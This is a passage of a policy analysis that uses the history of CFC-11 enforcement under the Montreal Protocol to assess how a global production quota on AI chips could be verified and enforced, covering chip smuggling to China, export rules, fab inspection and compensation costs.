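China gives its own account of the crackdown in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). The table lists what the authorities found at the three factories, including stocks of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material.

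| Found | Place | Hidden in or behind | Carbon tetrachloride (tonnes) | CFC-11 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Dandong, Liaoning | A seafood processing workshop | 145 | None listed |
| July 2018 | Mengzhou, Henan | An idle machine works | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| May 2019 | Bo'ai, Henan | An idle workshop at a resin company | 70 | 13 |

The 42.9 tonnes of CFC-11 seized is about 0.1 per cent of the panel's low estimate for a single year's production. The factories could have made much more before the raids, but investigators found no production records, at least in Liaoning. None of the three factories was in Shandong or Hebei.

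Inspectors also visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and used portable detectors to test products from 394 of them. Yang reports that they found CFC-11 at ten companies. China fined six of these a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 yuan ($35,000). At a saving of 1,000 yuan a tonne, a company would have saved enough to cover the average fine after using 233 tonnes. In a second campaign, from June to August 2019, officials tested products from 322 companies in eleven provinces and cities and sent samples from 37 of the companies to laboratories for retesting.

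These shares are far below the EIA's 18 out of 25. The first campaign began weeks after the EIA's report made news around the world, so companies had time to get rid of the evidence. The EIA may also have picked companies it already suspected.

Controlling the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, was probably the more useful step. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, had called for it in Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. Thousands of small companies make foam, but only 16 companies in China produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product. From June 2019, the environment ministry kept supervisors at all 16, in two-week shifts. It also ordered the companies to install meters that report their output continuously. Seven had done so by the end of September, and the rest had until the end of the year.

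The authorities gave the provinces portable detectors and built testing laboratories. Ten HCFC-22 makers set up a fund that offered informants 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, so a tip could earn more than the average fine in 2018. Fines stayed low for several years. China planned to revise its main regulation in 2020 but did not amend it until 2024, when it substantially increased the penalties.

### Why nobody found China in breach

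Only the parties can adopt a finding of non-compliance, and neither of their two decisions on the emissions found China in breach. In UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, from November 2018, they expressed "serious concern", commissioned studies from their expert panels and asked all countries to report any possible deviations. A year later, in UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any country that learned it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances "without undue delay". They also thanked governments for their information, singling out China's report on its crackdown.

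Accelerate Magazine (2019) reported that negotiators that year disagreed about whether to discuss accountability for the illegal production or only how to prevent it in future. They ended up focusing on prevention. Yang writes that China's inspections, seminars and detailed reports reassured the other governments, "ultimately avoiding formal attribution and penalty".

The treaty's accounting also made it difficult to find China in non-compliance. A plume detected over Jeju does not prove how many tonnes a country produced. The Implementation Committee relies on governments' own figures, and the illegal factories had reported nothing. Even the seized CFC-11 might not have counted, because the treaty subtracts destroyed gas from production and China said it had destroyed all of it. Any breach would have come from the gas the factories had already sold, for which there was no official figure.

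Another government could still have filed a complaint. Instead, the European Union had the emissions added to the July 2018 agenda as a general topic. Russia had reported itself in 1995, when its aid depended on the committee's approval, but China had no comparable reason to do so. China did have aid at risk, as the largest recipient of the Multilateral Fund, and Japan warned that donors might find it hard to keep up their payments if developing countries were still producing CFCs. The parties did not respond to that warning by placing a condition on China's aid in either decision.

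### From first emissions to detection and decline

| Event | Date | Time since the start of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Global emissions begin to rise | 2013 | |
| Montzka and colleagues submit their study | November 2017 | 4 years 10 months |
| The study appears | May 2018 | 5 years 4 months |
| The EIA reports on China's foam industry | July 2018 | 5 years 6 months |
| Rigby and colleagues locate the source | May 2019 | 6 years 4 months |
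| Scientists show the parties early signs of a fall | November 2019 | 6 years 10 months |
| Published studies confirm the fall | February 2021 | 8 years 1 month |

Undeclared production may have begun before 2013. Scientists had expected the concentration of CFC-11 to fall 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002, because old foam would have less of the gas left to release, but the decline did not speed up. They may have misjudged how much gas the foam held, or some factories may already have been making CFC-11 without declaring it.

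Much of the delay was unavoidable with atmospheric monitoring. The extra emissions were small compared with the roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 already in the air, and a year or two of unusual weather could have produced a similar signal. Researchers therefore needed several years of data, even though CFC-11, unlike a hidden stock of chips, spreads around the world by itself. Inspectors on the ground could have been faster, but Yang says Chinese regulators did not expect anyone to go back to CFC-11 and had no procedures or equipment to look for it. They concentrated on about 50 licensed producers and paid much less attention to the foam makers.

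Once the story was public, global emissions fell quickly. They were still 70,000 ± 10,000 tonnes in 2018, then dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) reports that eastern China's emissions were down to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, below the pre-2013 level of about 7,200 tonnes.

The timing suggests that publicity and the crackdown ended most of the production, but production may have started to change earlier. Factories usually make some CFC-12 along with CFC-11, and eastern China's CFC-12 emissions fell suddenly in about 2016. Its carbon tetrachloride emissions began to fall in about 2017. Producers may have changed their methods, or inspections for other kinds of pollution may already have closed some factories.

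The damage to the ozone layer was limited because the emissions did not last. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production added 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of emissions up to 2019. They expect this to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking for decades. New production may have added as much as 112,000 tonnes to the stock of unreleased CFC-11 in eastern China alone.

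### Unexplained emissions since then

Nobody yet knows whether all the illegal production stopped. Emissions in 2019 were still 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes above what scientists expected from foam and equipment made before 2010. An excess near 1,000 tonnes would be trivial, but one near 50,000 would mean that large-scale production was continuing or that the estimates for old foam were badly wrong. In July 2021 the EIA (2021) was still asking the parties to determine the size of the unexpected emissions and how much CFC-11 remained in products.

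The main unexplained emissions now are of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Air measurements put global emissions at 14,200 ± 700 tonnes in 2023, while known sources and reported destruction account for only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes that year, although China had reported 900 for the whole country. Around 60 per cent of global emissions therefore came from elsewhere. Unlike the CFC-11 production, these emissions don't require a secret factory, because a licensed plant can vent HFC-23 that it should destroy. The parties' technical panel, TEAP, returned to the question in September 2026 in its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2*.

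Monitoring has improved slowly. China planned to start building its own monitoring network in 2021 and to begin measurements in 2022. Large parts of Asia, Africa and South America still had few stations in 2024, and Yang points out that illegal producers can move to places with less monitoring. That year, the parties approved $400,000 to assess possible new sites. According to UNEP's record of the parties' November 2025 meeting, the European Union has also paid for a pilot project to measure emissions by region.

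## What the CFC black market implies for capped AI chips

CFC smugglers in the 1990s could buy from factories that sold openly, often legally, and only had to get the CFCs into a country that had banned them. A quota on AI chips that bound every producing country would remove that source, because chips would be scarce everywhere. Illegal supply could come only from a fab that exceeded its quota, or from a buyer who received chips legally and passed them to someone not allowed to have them.

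This happened with CFC-11 after 2010, when the illegal supply for foam came from undeclared factories.

A quota with exceptions would leave customs officers to judge from the papers whether a shipment was legal, as they did with CFCs. If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea capped their output now while China had ten more years to comply, buyers in the capped countries could order from Chinese fabs. Negotiators may well come under pressure to give China that extra time, since it would probably object to a freeze that kept it behind.

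The damage from exempting a country would depend on what it could make. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is on course to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Exempting a country with no advanced fabs would add no production. Exemptions by purpose, such as medical research, would be risky in any country because a chip's legality would depend on the use its owner declared, as with CFCs sold as feedstock.

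### CFCs and chips as contraband

AI chips are worth far more than CFCs for their weight. At the start of December 2026, Chinese black-market dealers were quoting $3 million for a server built around eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, according to a South China Morning Post story retold by 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. That is nearly six times what an 18-tonne container of CFC-12 fetched in early 1997. If the server weighs 150 kilograms, it is worth $20,000 a kilogram, against about $29 for CFC-12. Freight and bribes therefore hardly affect the profit. The $50,000 that one CFC smuggler paid border officials for each load would be less than 2 per cent of the price of one server.

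Chips are easier to identify than cylinders of CFC-12 because each chip has its own serial number. In late 2025 Nvidia used its records to audit Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and had imported at least 136,000 of them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

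Nobody could have audited a CFC dealer this way, but the audit was still inconclusive. A serial number helps only if someone goes to the building and reads it. It helps much less with a chip that a fab made without recording it, because no sales record would show that the chip was missing.

Chips last for years and keep their value, whereas CFC-12 leaked out of old car air conditioners, so garages had to keep buying more. The CFC black market faded once those cars were gone. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James 2026) reported that in June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling, five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. A year of poor enforcement would therefore add chips that stayed in use long after enforcement improved, though inspectors would also have years to find them.

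Electricity use might also reveal smuggled chips. A garage could keep a cylinder of CFCs in a cupboard, but thousands of accelerators need a data centre and a large power supply. In one American case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The same kind of reasoning made it look implausible that the "recycled" Russian CFCs were really recycled.

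Power demand is less useful for detecting small purchases, and useless if the government that could check it does not want to. *No Red Flags*, by the industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has ended up in China.

Substitutes would also affect a chip quota differently. Car owners who converted to HFC-134a no longer needed CFC-12, which helped the ozone layer, but a chip buyer who finds another way to train the same AI model defeats the purpose of the quota. James reports that Chinese buyers were already repurposing gaming processors, which a quota might leave out because most of them go into home computers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips, but a quota that included China would count those chips too. As chips under the quota became harder to get, buyers would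 pay more for any powerful ones it had missed.

Finally, demand for CFCs was falling, while demand for AI chips is growing fast. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. If demand at today's prices kept growing at that rate, a quota fixed at this year's output would meet 40 per cent of it next year and 16 per cent the year after. Growth may slow, and supply is not short everywhere, since American rental prices for the B300 fell by 7 per cent between October and late November 2026. But enforcing a chip quota would probably become harder each year, whereas CFC enforcement became easier as old cars were scrapped.

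### Renting chips abroad

CFC-12 has to be inside a car's air conditioner to cool the car, but a company can train an AI model remotely on chips in another country. Megaspeed put Nvidia servers in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

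The gap dates from 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. It repeated the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A new rule narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers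 it works with. This equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, launched in 2022. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries.

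Some ways around it remain. The seller has to know what the data centre will do, and a customer can lie, as CFC brokers did about their cargo's destination. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running smaller ones. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

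Even so, the rule seems to have affected prices within weeks. According to 方, rents for B300 chips inside China have risen by almost 10 per cent since mid-November, as customers who could no longer buy servers turned to renting. Blocking one route raised the value of chips already in China and increased the reward for smuggling in more.

Renting out chips does not break a production quota, because it leaves the number of chips unchanged, but it would matter a great deal if the quota exempted a country that makes chips. Under the Montreal Protocol, surplus CFCs from a developing country had to cross a border before an American garage could use them, so customs had some chance of seizing them. A fab in an exempt country could sell its chips to a domestic data centre, which could rent them to customers abroad without shipping anything through customs.

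### The evidence on chip smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it does not limit how many chips Nvidia can order from its manufacturers. The smuggled chips therefore left the factory legally. The smuggling is good evidence of how chips get diverted, but it is little help in predicting whether fabs would cheat on a quota.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that the company's chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", the first public admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia followed the export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain, and that it had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list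 in June 2025. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that Nvidia had developed software to help detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The admission is more credible because it was against Nvidia's interest, but it does not show how large the trade is.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. Its central estimate is that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

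Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by a dealer's typical sales, which gave about 700,000.

Both methods depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, an estimate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 89 per cent of the alleged total. Without Megaspeed, whose missing chips Nvidia says it has since found, the total falls from about 282,000 to 171,000, though Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China.

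The second method follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the same work. Because of this shared source, the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it looks. Repetition likewise added little support to the figure of 20 million pounds that American officials kept citing for CFCs. CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

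Prosecutors have provided firmer evidence, though few of the large cases have reached a verdict. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. They allege that people at the company sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China, but in the indictment they explicitly state only that $510 million worth arrived. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged smuggling operation. A smaller American case, against a firm called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 chips believed to have reached China.

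*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traced 50 small shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, less than the price of five B300 servers on today's black market. Chinese universities and institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips, for an average of about $30,000 each, as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers between July 2025 and January 2026.

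In most of the cases Grunewald describes, an obscure company ordered far more chips than its business could use and received them. In the oddest case, according to financing documents, a subsidiary of an internet alcohol retailer sold banned servers to a drone distributor, and Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, now rents them. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Customs records support this. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. With CFCs, the exporting country usually recorded more, because smugglers had to hide the goods from the importing country. Chip smugglers instead have to hide their shipments from the exporting country, and they have little reason to hide them in China, where reselling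 these chips is legal.

Mismatches of this kind can have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, largely because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. The figures also include ordinary servers that anyone may export. But the average machine sent to China from Malaysia and Indonesia was worth $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. The analysts estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

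Today's chip smuggling is also a limited guide to smuggling under a quota, because China does not help exporting countries stop it. If China had agreed to a quota, diversion would be illegal in both the exporting and importing countries, as CFC smuggling usually was, and Chinese police could inspect data centres that American investigators cannot enter. Diversion might then be harder than it is now, if China wanted the quota to work.

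### What it would take to deter a chip smuggler

A smuggler who risks only the goods breaks even when the chance of seizure is 1 − (cost ÷ sale price), the same formula used earlier for CFC-12. This break-even chance depends entirely on the markup, which has changed quickly for chips.

Epoch AI found resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in the cases up to 2025. The black-market price of a B300 server more than doubled over the six months to June 2026, from 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000), according to the Financial Times story in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million by late November, five to six times the American price, which implies an American price of about $620,000. Dealers in Shenzhen said in early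 December that the B300 had sold out, so few buyers may have paid the highest prices.

The table compares these prices with CFC-12 prices and two illustrative cases. In the first, a reseller buys a chip for $30,000 and sells it for $45,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. In the second, a fab secretly makes an extra chip for an assumed cost of $5,000 and sells it for $30,000. The last two columns give the fine that would reduce expected profit to zero, as a multiple of the sale value of the goods.

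| Case | Cost | Sale price | Break-even chance of seizure | Fine needed if 10% are seized | Fine needed if 25% are seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12, early 1997 (per pound) | $2 | $13 | 85% | 7.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Chip reseller, illustration | $30,000 | $45,000 | 33% | 2.3 times | 0.3 times |
| B300 server reseller, November 2026 | $620,000 | $3.4 million | 82% | 7.2 times | 2.3 times |
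| Overproducing fab, illustration | $5,000 | $30,000 | 83% | 7.3 times | 2.3 times |

At a markup of 50 per cent, a smuggler who loses one shipment in three makes no profit. At November 2026 prices, a reseller could lose four servers in five and still make a small profit, much like a CFC smuggler in 1997.

These figures apply only if the authorities seize the goods before the sale. In the largest chip cases they acted long after it, and Epoch AI's detection rate includes smuggling detected at any time. A seller who has already been paid keeps the money unless a court takes it, so seizing the chips later would not deter them on its own. If the chance of conviction after delivery is 25 per cent, deterring the reseller in the first illustration would take a fine of $60,000 a chip, four times the $15,000 profit.

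### Why the fab matters more under a quota

Export controls let resellers profit by making the same server more expensive in some countries than in others. A quota that applied everywhere would shrink that difference. Suppose it doubled the price of a $30,000 chip to $60,000 worldwide. A reseller would have to pay $60,000 and could profit only by finding a buyer who was barred from the legal market and would pay more. A fab could still make the chip for $5,000, so its profit on each illegal sale would rise from $25,000 to $55,000. It could then break even with a 92 per cent chance of seizure, up from 83 per cent. A tighter quota would therefore increase the quota rent from illegal production.

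Governments could make reselling profitable again by allotting chips below the market price. A laboratory that received a chip for $30,000 when others would pay $60,000 could double its money by selling it, and would still break even on average if the chance of seizure were 50 per cent. Auctioning the allotments would remove most of that incentive, but it would favour the richest buyers.

Diversion and overproduction also have different consequences. A diverted chip already counts toward the quota, so diversion puts computing power in the wrong hands without raising total production. Overproduction raises that total, which the quota exists to limit.

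A secret production run would need a supply of high-bandwidth memory. It would also need a customer, because fabs such as TSMC make chips to order and designers such as Nvidia earn much of the margin. But the customer can be a front. Proxies have already had Huawei's Ascend chips made outside China in breach of American rules. The November 2026 rule also tightens the checks on such orders, by leaving fabs and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not restricted.

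Quota rent also gives a licensed fab a lot to lose. A fab licensed to make a million chips a year, with a rent of $25,000 on each, would earn $25 billion in rent annually. Making 10,000 extra chips would bring in another $250 million. If the penalty were a year without a licence, a 1 per cent chance of being caught would be enough to cancel the expected gain. CFC smugglers rarely had anything comparable to lose, and neither would a hidden fab that had never held a licence. The deterrent also depends on a government being willing to close one of its most valuable factories for a year over a 1 per cent excess.

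## What the Russian cases imply for enforcing a quota on chip factories

A fab that could lose its licence has good reason to keep to its quota, as long as someone can count its chips and a government is willing to act on the count. In Russia, the Montreal Protocol's committee, the World Bank and a group of donors closed the plants of seven chemical companies in about six years. A quota would instead keep fabs running, which would make inspection harder and change who would need to be paid.

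### Counting the output of a running fab

The inspectors in Russia had to confirm that production was zero. They could look for a missing reactor or a blocked pipe, and come back later to see whether anyone had restored the equipment. If a fab's quota were 500,000 chips a year, inspectors would have to tell 500,000 from 550,000 while the machines ran day and night.

Russia's quotas for its own CFC plants are a discouraging precedent, because the government committee that set them also collected the output figures and could permit overruns. A chip quota would also need some flexibility, but under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have to agree to any production limit, so neither could quietly raise it for its own fabs as Russia's committee did.

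The best CFC precedent for watching a running plant comes from China, which in 2019 stationed supervisors at all 16 companies that produced carbon tetrachloride. Scher and colleagues mention two examples from outside the ozone treaty: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh any vehicle leaving certain plants if it was big enough to carry a missile, and sometimes X-ray it. Guarding the gate would not be enough at a chip factory, because a box that fits in a car boot can hold AI chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

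Under the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, inspectors would check a fab's logs and shipping papers, as well as the purchase records of large cloud companies. The purchase records are the most useful, because a fab could not falsify them without its customers' help. Under the proposal, either an international body or national regulators could appoint the inspectors. Russia's experience is a good reason to choose the international body.

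### Checking the inputs

In Russia, inspectors could compare a plant's declared output with its supplies of carbon tetrachloride. Inspectors could count some inputs to AI chips in a similar way.

| Input | Who supplies it | What inspectors could work out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed wafers | Mostly TSMC | The most chips the fab could have made | The share of working chips varies |
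| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Roughly how many accelerators it could equip | Misses designs that use other memory |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | How many finished accelerators there are | TSMC keeps both sets of records |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | How much capacity the fab has | Says little about actual output |

Counting wafers alone would be a poor check on chip production. For example, a fab that processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large AI chips, could make at most 600,000 chips. If 70 per cent work, it has 420,000 good chips. But it could tell inspectors that only 60 per cent work, declare 360,000 and secretly sell the other 60,000, and its wafer count would still be correct. A CFC plant could have exaggerated its losses too, but a fab's exaggeration would be harder to detect because the share of working chips varies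 widely, especially on a new process, and fabs treat it as a trade secret.

Memory makers' records provide a better check. If each accelerator in the example needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the hidden 60,000 chips need 480,000 stacks, and the fab would have to persuade one of the three memory makers to falsify its records as well. Packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, is even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC's process has no current alternative at a comparable scale or yield. But TSMC also makes most of the processors, so comparing packaging records with wafer records would mostly mean checking TSMC's records against each other.

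Inspectors would also have to tell AI chips from other chips, because fabs make phone processors with some of the same processes. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes brought in 61 per cent of its wafer revenue, as 박 reported in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026). Finished accelerators are easy to identify by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. For doubtful cases, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests taking sample chips apart in an independent laboratory and working with the companies that sell chip-design software. This method is meant to detect prohibited improvements in chips, but it could also expose an accelerator declared as something else.

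The quota's unit also matters, because designers would respond to a limit on the number of chips by making each chip more powerful. The Montreal Protocol handled a similar problem by weighting each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, and a chip quota could weight each design by its performance. Scher and colleagues already measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". But CFC-12 has had the same weight since 1987, while every new chip design would need a rating, and chipmakers would want low ratings so that they could make more chips under the quota.

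Finally, a hidden fab would leave no trace in the air. Atmospheric measurements exposed illegal CFC-11 production that inspectors had missed, although this took about five years. The lack of a similar check on chip production may not matter much yet. Koopmanschap and Barten think that frontier AI chips are too complex for anyone to make covertly, and expect this to remain true for the next few years. The greater danger is therefore a known fab that under-reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to help verify claims about chip production. They also warn that most of the technical methods they review need years of development, although physical access can often replace them.

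A complete shutdown would be much easier to verify than a quota. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists satellite images and electricity monitoring among the ways to confirm that a fab has stopped. Inspectors could not use either method to determine whether a working fab had made 10 per cent too many chips. The Russian inspections are thus a good model for a ban on new AI chips but only a partial one for a quota.

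### What compensation would cost

The World Bank put the cost of its Russian closure programme, the Special Initiative, at 63 cents per kilogram of 1995 output. That is about 2 per cent of the American black-market price of CFC-12 in early 1997, but Russian plants did not earn that price, so their own sales are a fairer comparison. At $2 a kilogram, the Chinese price in the 1990s, Russia's entire 1998 output would have sold for about $25 million, almost exactly what the seven companies were to share. Donors therefore paid about a year's sales to close the industry, at a time when it was using less than a tenth of its capacity.

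The companies that make AI chips are in the opposite position. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes TSMC's record profit to strong demand for AI. The company kept 58.7 per cent of its revenue as operating profit that quarter. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that it expected revenue to rise from $46.7 billion to more than $52 billion the next quarter. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips and pays others to make them, earns even more. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and the company's gross margin was 74.8 per cent. Four such quarters would bring in $430 billion in data-centre sales and, at the same margin, $322 billion in gross profit.

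The table estimates how much gross profit Nvidia would lose in the first year of a production limit if prices stayed the same. The slower case assumes data-centre sales would have grown by 12 per cent a quarter without the limit, the rate implied by Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in total revenue for the next quarter. The faster case assumes growth of 110 per cent over the year, the same as in the year to October.

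| Limit on output | Loss, slower growth | Loss, faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the current rate | $109 billion | $201 billion |
| Half the current rate | $270 billion | $362 billion |
| Complete stop | $431 billion | $523 billion |

Compensating Nvidia for one year of a complete stop would thus cost at least 17,000 times what the Russian companies were to share. TSMC would also have a claim. If half of its revenue came from AI chips, it would lose about $60 billion a year in gross profit, and probably more, because it would still have to pay for idle fabs. Compensating memory makers and other chip designers would add to the cost. No environmental fund is this large. The highest estimate of what the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund needs for 2027 to 2029 is $1.69 billion, which is about two days of Nvidia's gross profit.

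But a freeze might need no compensation, because limiting supply raises prices. Nvidia would recover its whole loss from a freeze if prices rose by 25 per cent in the slower case or 47 per cent in the faster case. If customers spent as much as they would have without the freeze, prices would rise by 34 or 62 per cent respectively. Nvidia would then earn more than it would have without the freeze, because it would have the same revenue and fewer chips to pay for. Its customers would bear the cost. Russia's plants could not recover their losses this way, because their early quotas were too high to make CFCs scarce and closure then ended their sales.

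Who received this quota rent would depend on who held the quota. If the fabs held it, TSMC could capture much of the rent by raising its prices to Nvidia, and Nvidia might then be the one asking for compensation. A sudden cut would also disrupt existing contracts. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had reached $390 billion by October, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is nearly equal to a year of data-centre sales. Announcing a cut well in advance would give Nvidia time to reduce its orders.

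The rent could also replace the donors' money. If a large fab earned $25 billion a year in quota rent, a regulator could collect it as a charge and return 70 per cent, the share that the Russian companies had to wait for, once inspectors had confirmed the year's count. A fab that cheated would lose this refund, which would come from its own earnings rather than from taxpayers.

It would be riskier to copy the rule that nobody received the final payment until everybody had complied. The seven Russian companies answered to one government, which had promised to shut any plant that refused to comply. No single government has that power over all the fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. If TSMC's refund depended on every other fab's compliance, a small Chinese plant could hold up billions of dollars by exceeding its quota, and the Chinese government might not object. The rule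 would work better among fabs in a single country.

### Who could press a chip producer

Russia gave in partly because it wanted money from the Global Environment Facility and needed to keep its legal export markets. Its Western customers could easily do without Russian CFCs.

Customers could not do without TSMC. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion last quarter, of which $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies, most of them American. If the United States refused Taiwanese chips to punish a breach of the quota, its own technology industry would suffer first. Even suspending one fab's licence for a year could hurt customers as much as it hurt the fab.

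Suppliers have more leverage. A government could withhold lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory from a fab that cheated. The fab would soon be unable to finish its accelerators without memory. If it were denied new lithography machines, it could keep using the ones it had but could not expand. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore recommends that governments allow chip-making equipment only into countries that are likely to accept inspections later. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by requiring both the United States and China to approve even equipment sales between member states, so each could block the other's new fabs.

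Taiwan and South Korea would probably yield to this kind of pressure. China is a harder case, because the United States has already used much of its leverage. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China, so a threat to cut China off would change little, but an offer to restore supply might achieve more. Legal access to the best chips could then reward compliance and give other governments something to withdraw, as GEF money did in Russia. That offer will become less attractive, though, as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips.

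Nobody could put comparable pressure on the United States. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement whose members cannot shut down each other's AI development, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for its reputation did not stop Russia from making CFCs for almost five years after its deadline.

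### How long closure took

Russia's plants stopped production five years and seven months after the government warned that it might miss the deadline. The delay did limited harm for most of that time because Russian production was falling.

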